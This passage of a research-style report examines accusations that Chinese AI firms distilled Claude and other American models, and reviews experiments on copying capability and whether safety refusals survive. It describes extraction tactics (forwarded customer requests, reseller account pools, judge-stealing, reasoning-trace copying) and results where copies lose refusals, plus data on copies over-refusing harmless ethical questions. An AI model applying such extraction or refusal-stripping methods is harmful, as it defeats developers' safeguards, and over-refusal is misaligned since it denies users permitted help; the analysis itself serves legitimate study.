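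Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed off Claude's answers as their own. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. The customers got better answers, and both companies saved exchanges for training, which gave them realistic prompts paired with strong replies.

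Xiaomi saved users' conversations with its MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude. As far as Anthropic could tell, it did not serve Claude's answers to those users. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one MiMo model partly to collect such conversations, because most of the copying began as the trial was ending. But companies also run free trials to attract customers.

Forwarding makes it harder to infer a company's motive from the topics of the queries, because its customers wrote the prompts. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded a request for help analysing camera footage of a single person's movements, and it thinks the user likely worked for the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. The better explanation for these requests is that some of the companies' customers work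 in surveillance and did not know that Claude was answering, though the prompts alone could suggest that Moonshot and DeepSeek were extracting surveillance skills.

### How far to trust the accusers

Neither the companies nor the agencies have published their raw evidence, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of how it identified the companies in its February post. Anthropic says it used network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It says it also traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

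Some of Anthropic's account is nonetheless easy to believe. SenseTime and Alibaba allegedly used Claude to build parts of their own training systems, and their engineers would have had to show Claude the code. That would explain how Anthropic knows so much about what happened to Claude's answers after they left its servers. Anthropic has no comparable view of a finished model, so its statements about how the companies processed the answers deserve more confidence than its statements about how much those answers contributed to Qwen or Kimi. Its September claim that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to copies also deserves less confidence, because it needs experiments to support it.

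Attribution is more prone to error when resellers are involved. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's pools of accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool, and some of the accounts in it also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic presents this as proof that the companies use the same resellers. It also means that a suspicious account doesn't identify a company by itself, and that some exchanges could be counted in the wrong company's total. SCSP makes the related point that using a reseller does not prove that a customer is distilling anything.

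The accusers, including the government, also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with every company it has accused, and it has long supported limits on the export of advanced chips to China. In its February post, Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits, since copying on this scale also takes advanced chips. SecureWorld reads the government's September advisory as part of a broader push by the administration, alongside the White House memo on distillation. Officials have also considered several ways to restrict Chinese models in the United States, as Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

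The accusations may still be true. Making them also has a downside for Anthropic, which has to admit each time that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its controls. But the accusers are likely to choose the description that helps their case, and the claim about "the critical core" of Chinese AI development goes far beyond what any count of exchanges can support.

The advisory is only partly independent of what Anthropic had already said. It repeats the accounts in Anthropic's February post of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek asking models to narrate their reasoning, so it adds little confirmation on those points. The agencies do seem to have had other sources, since they name StepFun, which Anthropic had not, and list queries to GPT, Gemini and Grok that Anthropic could not have seen. They also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the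 campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they offer this as an inference and present no direct evidence of state direction.

### Models that came out too late

At least one claim in the advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI can't be right as written. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 was released in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, and R1 in January 2025, according to the LessWrong post *GPT-5*, so both models were out months before that period ended.

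At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to R1 as DeepSeek first released it. These are the four Claude models, the two Gemini 2.5 previews, GPT-5 and Grok 4. *The 18 Months That Rewrote AI* dates the release of the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, to 24 February 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also falls outside the agencies' own period, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives its release date as 29 September 2025.

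DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and kept their names, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. Or they may have correctly listed the models that DeepSeek queried but given the wrong dates and purposes. In either case, the list is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek used these American models at some point, but poor evidence about the original R1. Only the older GPT models on the list could have been used for that version.

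The mistake matters because the agencies use the distillation claim to attack DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency. They say its published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the extracted data. That figure comes from the technical report on V3, an earlier model than R1. The agencies may be right that DeepSeek used GPT-4 or GPT-4o for V3, but they don't estimate what the data was worth.

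The Moonshot list has oddities too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to use it. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, though Nano Banana is Google's nickname for the same model. These small slips suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most prominent accusation about a single model concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came close to the best American models on several rankings. On 22 July Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers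 had gone into K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time between the two models' releases to use Fable's answers.

In Interconnects, Lambert wrote that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", if at all. He credited Moonshot's own engineering, including design changes and better training data. Moonshot says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor.

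Lambert and Brand explain that copied answers are most useful before reinforcement learning begins, when a developer shows its model good examples. A few years ago, a company could get close to the best models by collecting more of these examples. Now the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. A big run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and Lambert argues that using Fable or GPT-5.6 to grade them all would be far too slow and expensive. He and Brand add that if copying were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its answers, and nobody has done so.

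Part of this argument looks weaker after the September disclosures. Zhipu and Xiaomi did use Claude to grade answers, and Alibaba sent Claude 151 million exchanges in three months. The comparison is loose, since one attempt at a long task can take many exchanges and Alibaba mostly queried Opus models, which are cheaper than Fable. But cost evidently didn't stop Alibaba from using Claude on that scale. Anthropic also says that distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Lambert also has a stake, since he has built open models and says openly that governments should do nothing about distillation.

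Zvi Mowshowitz takes an intermediate position in *On Kimi K3*. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". K3's practical performance is roughly what he would expect from a new Kimi model of that size. He adds that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little. That seems right, so the dispute over how much K3 gained does not settle whether Moonshot had a motive to distil Claude.

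The government is still the only source for the claim about Fable in particular. The September advisory repeats that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but Anthropic's report from the same month does not support this. It mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. In Moonshot's case, it says the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus. Perhaps the agencies have evidence that Anthropic chose not to publish, but Anthropic had every reason to report the theft of its best model.

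SCSP concludes that benchmark scores can't distinguish gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation. By its rough reading of a chart of Epoch AI's index, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. Later figures put Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. If distillation were the main reason the gap had narrowed, one would not expect it to widen during 2025, when the agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling American models. However, it might have widened even more without the distillation.

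### Replies and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not replied to the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, when the paper covered the June accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder", driven by anxiety about losing technological dominance. He also said that the whole industry uses distillation.

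The accusers accept that last point and object only to copying by deception and without permission. Tian's answer doesn't address whether Alibaba copied in this way. His remark about the ladder is more persuasive as a comment on Anthropic's interests, given the company's position on chip exports. Tian also has an interest in the dispute through his connection to SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

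Western critics instead accuse Google, OpenAI and Anthropic of hypocrisy. They say the companies trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and now object when others train on their models' output. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026), which covered Google's February disclosure, said the company had cast itself as "the victim and the hero" and called its talk of intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position".

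The developers can answer that these campaigns involved fake identities, stolen payment cards and stolen credentials, while reading public web pages involves none of these. They can add that Moonshot and DeepSeek exposed their own customers' data in the process. This is a good reply to the claim that the two practices are the same, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a developer has no right to control what others learn from its model's answers, and who could condemn the stolen cards and still see nothing wrong with the copying.

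The charge of hypocrisy matters for what governments should do about extraction and whether "theft" is a fair word for it. It gives no reason to doubt that the campaigns took place or that the copiers were after capability. Google called the people who tried to clone Gemini "commercially motivated", and Tian complains that American companies want to stop Chinese ones from catching up.

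## Experiments on how much capability a copy gains

The accused companies went to a lot of trouble to get Claude's answers, so they presumably expected to gain from them. The best-known early experiment on copying suggests that they would have gained less than they expected. Later experiments found much larger gains, but the size varies greatly with the base model and the data, and nobody has measured what Qwen or Kimi gained from Claude.

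### Style without ability

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced results that looked almost as good as ChatGPT, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which raters who didn't check the facts mistook for ability.

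Adding more imitation data hardly helped, while a larger base model helped a lot. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would do better to improve their base models than to copy. But copying a narrow skill already worked in 2023. When they generated training data that resembled one particular test of factual questions, the copies improved on that test, although broad conversational data had made them worse at it.

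Copiers now start from much stronger base models, and many train on reasoning traces, which ChatGPT did not produce at the time.

### Training on the working

The answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, which doesn't show the copy how to reach it. A reasoning trace contains hundreds of small steps, including checks and false starts. The base model can probably already do many of these steps, so training mainly has to make it more likely to do them in a sensible order. This is much easier than teaching it new facts.

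DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave the first large demonstration. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces, keeping only those traces that led to correct answers. It then trained six open models on this data, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Five of them appear below with their scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

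| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Copy based on Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Copy based on Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Copy based on Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Copy based on Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Copy based on Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% |
| R1, the original | 79.8% |

Every copy was trained on the same data, so the differences come from the base models. Size matters a great deal among the smallest models, but the Llama copy scores slightly lower than the largest Qwen copy despite having more than twice as many parameters. What the base model learned before the copying evidently matters too.

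DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without any of R1's traces. That version scored 47.0%, 25.6 points below the copy. For a developer with a small model, copying a stronger one was cheaper and worked better than having the small one learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek added that surpassing the original would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

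All this distillation was authorised. DeepSeek owned R1 and could read every trace in full, so its results are a best case for an outsider. Owners also have the advantage of seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025) describes a small model that scored 55.0% on the same competition after training on stored answers from larger Qwen models. It reached 74.4% when Alibaba had it generate its own answers and trained it to match the larger model's probabilities for those answers more closely.

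### How many exchanges, and which ones

The Frontier Model Forum writes that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier can obtain and how much computing power they have for training. The experiments show that the quality of the answers also matters, since a thousand good exchanges can improve a copy more than ten thousand ordinary ones.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, copied reasoning from a Gemini model that showed its traces at the time. They gathered 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, collected Gemini's reasoning for each, and then selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Their base model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME. After training on the 1,000 examples it scored 50.0%, and Gemini itself scored 60.0%. The share of the gap recovered is therefore

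$$\frac{50.0 - 26.7}{60.0 - 26.7} \approx 70\%$$

The competition has only 30 problems, so these scores represent 8, 15 and 18 correct answers, and the 70% is rough. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, which led to 11 correct answers, and on all 59,000, which led to 16. Selecting the 1,000 examples carefully therefore helped nearly as much as adding the other 58,000. It reduced the amount of training but not the number of queries, because they had collected Gemini's reasoning for the whole set before choosing from it.

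In an October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared six extraction methods under matched conditions, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the original and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. They measured ability as average accuracy on six public tests, most of them multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. They varied the number of queries for four of the methods.

| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
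|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD: train on the original's answers | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| SODA: also learn to prefer those answers to the copy's own | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| Model Leeching: keep only the final answer from each reply | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| QEDKS: generate follow-up questions from earlier answers | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |

Using a hundred times more queries barely improved the copies, and for two of the four methods it made them worse. The remaining two methods, which Liu and colleagues tested only at 1,000 queries, did worse than any of these four. One of them, GAD, trains the copy to write answers that another model can't distinguish from the original's. It had the best score of the six on school mathematics problems, 86.1%, but scored only 35.1% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

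Liu and colleagues do not report scores for the original or the untrained base model, so readers can't calculate how much of the gap between them the copy closed, but the training settings allow a guess about the base model. In the simplest method, SeqKD, the copy processed 32 examples before each adjustment of its weights and went through the data once. With 100 queries, its weights were adjusted at most four times, each time slightly, so the copy that scored 60.7% was probably still very close to the base model. If so, training on 10,000 queries left the copy's ability about where it began. That training also made its writing worse. Repeated four-token sequences rose from 12% of its output to 46%, and its answers became much less similar to the original's.

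This is consistent with the results from DeepSeek and *s1*. About 80% of Liu and colleagues' prompts were ordinary chatbot conversations and only 6% were mathematics, so a set of 1,000 contained about 60 mathematics problems. The base model was also already a finished assistant from the same family as the original and shared much of its style. In 2023, too, training on broad conversational data did little to improve knowledge. The benchmark is decent evidence about cheap, unselective copying, but provides little evidence about what a company could gain by collecting millions of coding traces.

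Another result hints that the working matters. With 1,000 queries, Model Leeching, which discards the working, scored 77.5% on the school mathematics problems, against 84.8% for SeqKD. It scored higher on MMLU, with 63.4% against 58.6%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the working, because Model Leeching also used different prompts and adjusted the weights more aggressively.

The best method can also change with the base model. QEDKS lost to SeqKD by 2.0 points with the Llama models, but beat it by 5.7 points when Liu and colleagues copied a large Qwen model into a small one that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

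### Full traces against summaries

In October, Anthropic published the experiment closest to the campaigns of 2026. The model being copied was a leading commercial one, and the experiment tested the kind of work that Alibaba and Moonshot were copying. Anthropic took a pretrained Claude model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and trained one copy on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. It then tested both copies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in which hidden tests check whether the model's changes to the code work. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that the copy trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% and the copy trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

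The difference of 8.6 points amounts to 43 problems. On a test of this size, luck in the choice of problems would typically shift the difference between two such scores by less than three points, so it is unlikely to explain the result. Full traces contain something useful for programming that summaries leave out.

That is a finding about traces, and it leaves open how much the copies gained from Opus overall. Both copies learned from Opus, so the 8.6 points leave out whatever they gained in common. To find the whole gain, one would also need the score of the pretrained model. The original's score is available: Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* gives it as 88.6%, citing Anthropic's own documentation. If the base model scored $b$, the copy with full reasoning recovered

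$$\frac{80.4 - b}{88.6 - b}$$

of the gap. The table shows how much this depends on $b$.

| Base model's score (hypothetical) | Share recovered with full reasoning | Share recovered with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 81% |
| 40% | 83% | 65% |
| 60% | 71% | 41% |
| 70% | 56% | 10% |

If the pretrained model could fix almost no software, summaries were nearly as useful to the copier as full traces. If it already solved 70% of the problems, summaries added almost nothing. The two published scores are compatible with both cases. Only the remaining gap to the original doesn't depend on $b$. It was 8.2 points with full reasoning and 16.8 with summaries, assuming Anthropic tested Opus and the copies in the same way.

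Even with the missing score, a rival could not fully tell how much it would gain by copying Opus. A model fresh from pretraining has never practised following instructions or using tools, so it may do very badly at fixing software, and almost any competent training would improve it. The rival would want to compare the copy with the same pretrained model after the best training the rival could do without Opus, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't include such a model.

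OpenAI reported a similar result in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained models on coding and defensive security work, and those that had seen exact reasoning traces outperformed those that had seen summaries, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI compared the models after a light round of reinforcement learning, so the advantage survived at least some further training, though a full-scale run might still erase it.

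Both companies hide their models' reasoning from customers. O'Shei complains that users pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process goes wrong. Both companies would like a good justification for hiding the reasoning, but the finding is still believable because it agrees with DeepSeek's results and with the experiment on GPT-5.6-Luna, in which even made-up reasoning worked better than answers alone.

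### Copying a judge

A copier who needs only one skill can use far fewer exchanges. Sun and colleagues tried to copy the ability to judge other models' answers, which is what Zhipu and Xiaomi were using Claude for. The models they copied from included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their main copies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and they limited themselves to about 300 or about 2,000 queries.

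The JudgeStealer method begins with a pool of prompts, each with several answers written by different models. It picks the cases from which the copy should learn most: those unlike earlier ones, those where the copy is unsure, and those where the copy seems to favour an answer for its length or position. The original model then scores each answer from 1 to 10. JudgeStealer turns these scores into further training data without querying the original again. For example, if three answers to the same prompt receive 8, 6 and 3, the copier also knows the winner of three head-to-head comparisons and the full ranking.

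Across many combinations of original, copy and data, the highest accuracy any copy reached was 73.3% at scoring single answers, 87.0% at choosing between two and 71.6% at ranking a list. In one typical case, with a GPT model as the original, the copy's score came within a point of the original's 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the best competing method. A copier who learns from scores can't expect to do much better than 87.0% at choosing between two answers, because the originals' own scores agreed with their direct choices only 88.7% of the time on average.

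A cheap copied judge would weaken Lambert's argument that a leading model is too slow and expensive to grade a big reinforcement learning run. A copier could buy a few thousand grades, train a small judge on them, and use that judge for the rest instead of paying for more. But Sun and colleagues' judges graded answers to general instructions, and judging hours of software work is surely harder. A weak judge also works less well in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

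### From the laboratory to Chinese models

The experiments show that an attacker seeking capability can gain a lot from extraction, given a good base model and carefully chosen traces on a subject where a machine can check the answers. These results aren't enough to conclude that extraction explains why Chinese models are so good, because in most of the experiments the copier did little besides copying, while companies like Alibaba and Moonshot do a lot of other work.

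The Center for a New American Security points out that copied material can enter a commercial model's training at any stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. At each stage, the company could also improve the model in other ways, such as with its own data, better algorithms or more computing power. If Moonshot had not copied Claude, it would have put the effort into one of those, so it would have lost less than the full gain measured between a laboratory copy and its base model.

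Reinforcement learning alone can produce gains that an outsider who saw only the scores could easily mistake for successful copying. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) describe how the American company Cognition gave further reinforcement learning to Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which had already had a lot of it. The model's score on FrontierCode, a programming test, rose from 30.1% to 42.3%, which closed 74% of the gap to Opus 4.8, at 46.5%. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, it closed 39% of the gap. Pan and colleagues attribute the gains to their own reinforcement learning, which had better data, more stable training and better infrastructure. Kimi K2.7 may well have learned from Claude earlier, but that can't explain the gains Cognition added.

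Perhaps for this reason, the published estimates of what distillation contributed to Chinese models are all qualitative. In February Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The American agencies' phrase "critical core" is stronger, while Lambert and Mowshowitz both put the contribution to Kimi K3 much lower.

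Some of this disagreement is about what to compare the gain with. Suppose the best American model scores 80, and a Chinese model scores 76 with extraction but would have scored 72 without it. The four points gained are about 5% of the Chinese model's score, but half of the eight points the company needed to catch up. Lambert was asking what made K3 good, while Anthropic was asking why Chinese developers are keeping up despite export controls, so they could agree that extraction added four points and still disagree about whether that is a lot.

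Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* responded to Anthropic's February accusations by arguing that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were "only scratching the surface" by the standards of model training. That count is small compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to copy R1, but *s1* got a large improvement from 1,000 examples, so a low count doesn't prove a small effect. The count is also no longer low. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek was about 80 times higher, though not every exchange would have made a useful training example.

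It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning has made copied examples less valuable, as Lambert believes. DeepSeek's comparison favours copying, but it used a model with 32 billion parameters and a much stronger original. Kimi K3 is vastly larger and performs close to the models it supposedly copied, so it has less to learn from them and more capacity to learn from its own attempts. Cognition's result also suggests that reinforcement learning can still produce large gains. In favour of copying, Anthropic's copy came within about eight points of Opus 4.8 on a test of practical programming. But Anthropic started with a pretrained Claude model that hadn't been through a rival's own reinforcement learning, so its result can't show how much Opus's traces would have added to a model like K3.

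## Experiments on whether safeguards survive copying

Coding tests don't measure whether a copy still refuses to write malware. A smaller group of experiments has checked what happens to trained refusals when the copier doesn't try to remove them. A copy's owner can also remove refusals deliberately, but so can anyone who holds a model's weights, whether or not the model was extracted.

A copy may fail to acquire the original model's refusals, and it may also lose refusals that its base model had before training. Suppose the original refuses 95% of harmful requests and the base model refuses 60%. If the copy also refuses 60%, the original's refusals have not transferred, but the copier's model refuses as often as it did before. If the copy refuses only 30%, the training has also damaged the base model's refusals. An experiment therefore has to test all three models on the same prompts, and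 several of the experiments below leave one out.

### Why refusals might get lost

A copier who sends only coding questions collects few refusals to train on. Filtering removes most of those, because a refusal always fails a coding test.

Rules are also harder to see in a model's answers than skills are. Every good program a model writes demonstrates how to program, but a rule against helping with nerve agents shows only when somebody asks about them. A model without the rule would answer an ordinary programming question the same way. This may be why the copies of a censored Chinese model described earlier learned its financial reasoning but none of its censorship.

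Neither point explains why a copy would refuse less often than its own base model. The new training would have to damage refusals that are already there. In a harmless data set, a helpful answer follows every request, so training may make helpful answers more likely after harmful requests too. Refusals may also be unusually easy to damage. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a single direction in a model's internal activations controlled most of its refusals. Training that happens to move the model slightly along that direction would weaken its refusals on many subjects. This kind of damage doesn't depend on who wrote the answers in the training data.

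### A medical model and its copy

Jahan and Sun (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They sent 48,000 harmless questions from public medical data sets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. The training took 16 hours on one graphics processor, and they estimated that the attack cost about $12.

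Jahan and Sun then gave all three models 50 harmful prompts they wrote by hand, on subjects such as forging prescriptions and faking symptoms. An automated classifier marked each answer as safe or unsafe. They also counted how often each model declined to give a substantive answer. The 95% intervals in the table are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Model | Unsafe answers out of 50 | Share unsafe | 95% interval | Declined to answer |
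|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Meditron-7B) | 33 | 66% | 52–78% | 43 |
| Base model (LLaMA-3 8B) | 23 | 46% | 33–60% | 11 |
| Copy | 43 | 86% | 74–93% | 3 |

The copy was far less safe than its base model, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The intervals for the copy and the original overlap slightly, but the evidence for a difference is stronger than the overlap suggests because both models answered the same prompts. Their verdicts differed on ten prompts, and the copy had ten more unsafe answers in total, so the copy's answer must have been the unsafe one in all ten cases. If the two models were equally safe, a ten-to-zero split would occur about once in 500 tries.

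It is less clear what the copy lost, because Meditron itself had weak safeguards. It gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the prompts, more than the base model did. Even a perfect imitation of Meditron would have raised LLaMA-3's share of unsafe answers from 46% to 66%. That is half the rise Jahan and Sun observed, so the experiment can't show whether a copy of a well-guarded model would keep its refusals.

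The two measures also conflict for Meditron. If it declined 43 prompts and gave 33 unsafe answers, at least 26 replies must have been counted as both refusals and unsafe. Some of its replies were closer to warnings than refusals. Asked how someone could fake a heart attack, for example, it said this was possible but unethical and inadvisable. The classifier may also have reacted to the subject of the prompt as well as the answer. Going by the number of prompts declined, Meditron was cautious and the copy acquired none of its caution, while LLaMA-3 refused few prompts to begin with. The copy did worst on both measures.

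Jahan and Sun repeated the test on 5,000 prompts. The copy gave unsafe answers to 65.3% of them, compared with 48.9% for the original and 47.7% for the base model. The difference was less than half as large as in the earlier test. The extra prompts add less certainty than their number suggests, because another model produced them mostly by rewording the handwritten ones.

The copy also may not have reproduced Meditron closely. Jahan and Sun write that it matched Meditron's medical reasoning, but they measured how similar the two models' answers were. On one standard measure, the copy's answers were less similar to Meditron's than the untouched base model's were (0.42 against 0.50). On another, they were slightly more similar (0.35 against 0.32). The study shows that training LLaMA-3 on thousands of medical answers made it less safe, but it would take another experiment to show that the answers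 had to come from Meditron.

### Copying or any further training

Researchers knew before the extraction dispute that further training could weaken refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, could compromise the model's safety even when nobody intended it. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer-service records might weaken its refusals this way without extracting anything.

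Testing whether copying adds anything to this requires training the same base model twice, once with the original's help and once on similar data from another source. Jahan and Sun did not make this comparison. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues came closest in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). They took three small chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. In one condition, the models learned from the reference answers alone. In the other, half of the training signal came from those answers and half from the probabilities that a larger model of the same family assigned to each token.

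Budathoki and colleagues mainly studied formatting. Developers normally train chat models with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers trained one version of each model with the markers and another on plain text, then tested every version with the markers, as a user would encounter it. The table shows what share of the harmful requests in two collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the models complied with after training with markers.

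| Base model and test | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Both kinds of training made the models more compliant in every row. Ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance by 11.8 points on average and copying raised it by 15.5, so about three quarters of the increase occurred without any original model. Most of the difference comes from Llama on HarmBench. On plain text, the increases were much smaller and almost equal, at 3.5 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.8 for copying.

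The choice of format therefore mattered more than the presence of an original. The models copied with markers also followed instructions better, scoring 29 to 30 for overlap with reference answers, against 24 to 25 for the versions copied on plain text. A copier who looked only at performance would therefore pick markers, the format that did more harm to refusals.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the copy's format is the main cause of the damage, but their figures suggest that the original's format matters just as much. When Gemma received the markers but its original received plain text, Gemma complied with 18.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests, only slightly more than before training. The rate rose to 51.4% only when both models received the markers.

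This is one experiment on models of two to three billion parameters, and some of its results for two other test sets are unusable because fractions seem to have been entered in columns of percentages. The copies also learned from the original's full probabilities, which outsiders seldom see. When only the original's text is available, copying and ordinary fine-tuning use the same formula and differ only in who wrote the answers, so one would expect their results to be at least as similar. Nobody has run that comparison with a model like Claude.

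As a control, König and colleagues had two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained fresh copies of both models on those answers. Out of 100 harmful prompts, the number that got an unsafe answer rose from 1 to 2 for Llama and from 4 to 6 for Qwen, which could easily be chance. Training on harmless answers is evidently not enough to make a model stop refusing harmful prompts.

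These models were trained on answers they would have given anyway, so the training had little to change. In the medical study, by contrast, LLaMA-3 was learning to write like a very different model, and its loss fell from 1.79 to 0.15. Perhaps training weakens refusals more the further it moves a model from where it started. Kini and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They measured how far several reasoning models had drifted from ordinary chat models and found that those that had drifted most tended to behave worst. But the relationship was loose, and they describe the measurement as diagnostic, not as evidence of a cause.

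### Copies of reasoning models

Most real copiers in 2026 wanted reasoning ability, so Kini and colleagues' main comparison is relevant. They compared ten reasoning models, trained in three different ways, with ordinary instruction-tuned models of similar size. Four were DeepSeek's copies of R1. Three were s1.1 models, successors to *s1* that also learned from a stronger model's traces, but from far fewer than DeepSeek's copies did. The other three were trained with reinforcement learning.

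| Measure (lower is better) | Instruction-tuned | R1 copies | s1.1 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of text under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
| Stereotyped answers under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Refusals of harmless ethical questions | 0.5% | 32.0% | 82.7% | 15.8% |

The R1 copies were hardly more toxic than the ordinary models, but they gave stereotyped answers about twice as often. They were better at protecting privacy. After seeing examples of how to decline, they leaked personal details in 5.1% of cases, against 22.4% for the ordinary models. But on a set of harmful requests, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. The same copies also refused nearly a third of the harmless ethical questions, so a single count of refusals would have missed that they were both too compliant and too strict.

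DeepSeek built these four copies from pretrained Qwen and Llama models, which had not yet been through the training that normally teaches refusals. Kini and colleagues compared the copies with siblings that were tuned separately, so the fall from 80% to 20% shows that DeepSeek's data taught less refusal than ordinary instruction tuning does, not that refusals were lost in copying. The comparison leaves out R1 itself, so it can't show whether the copies refused less often than R1 or about as rarely.

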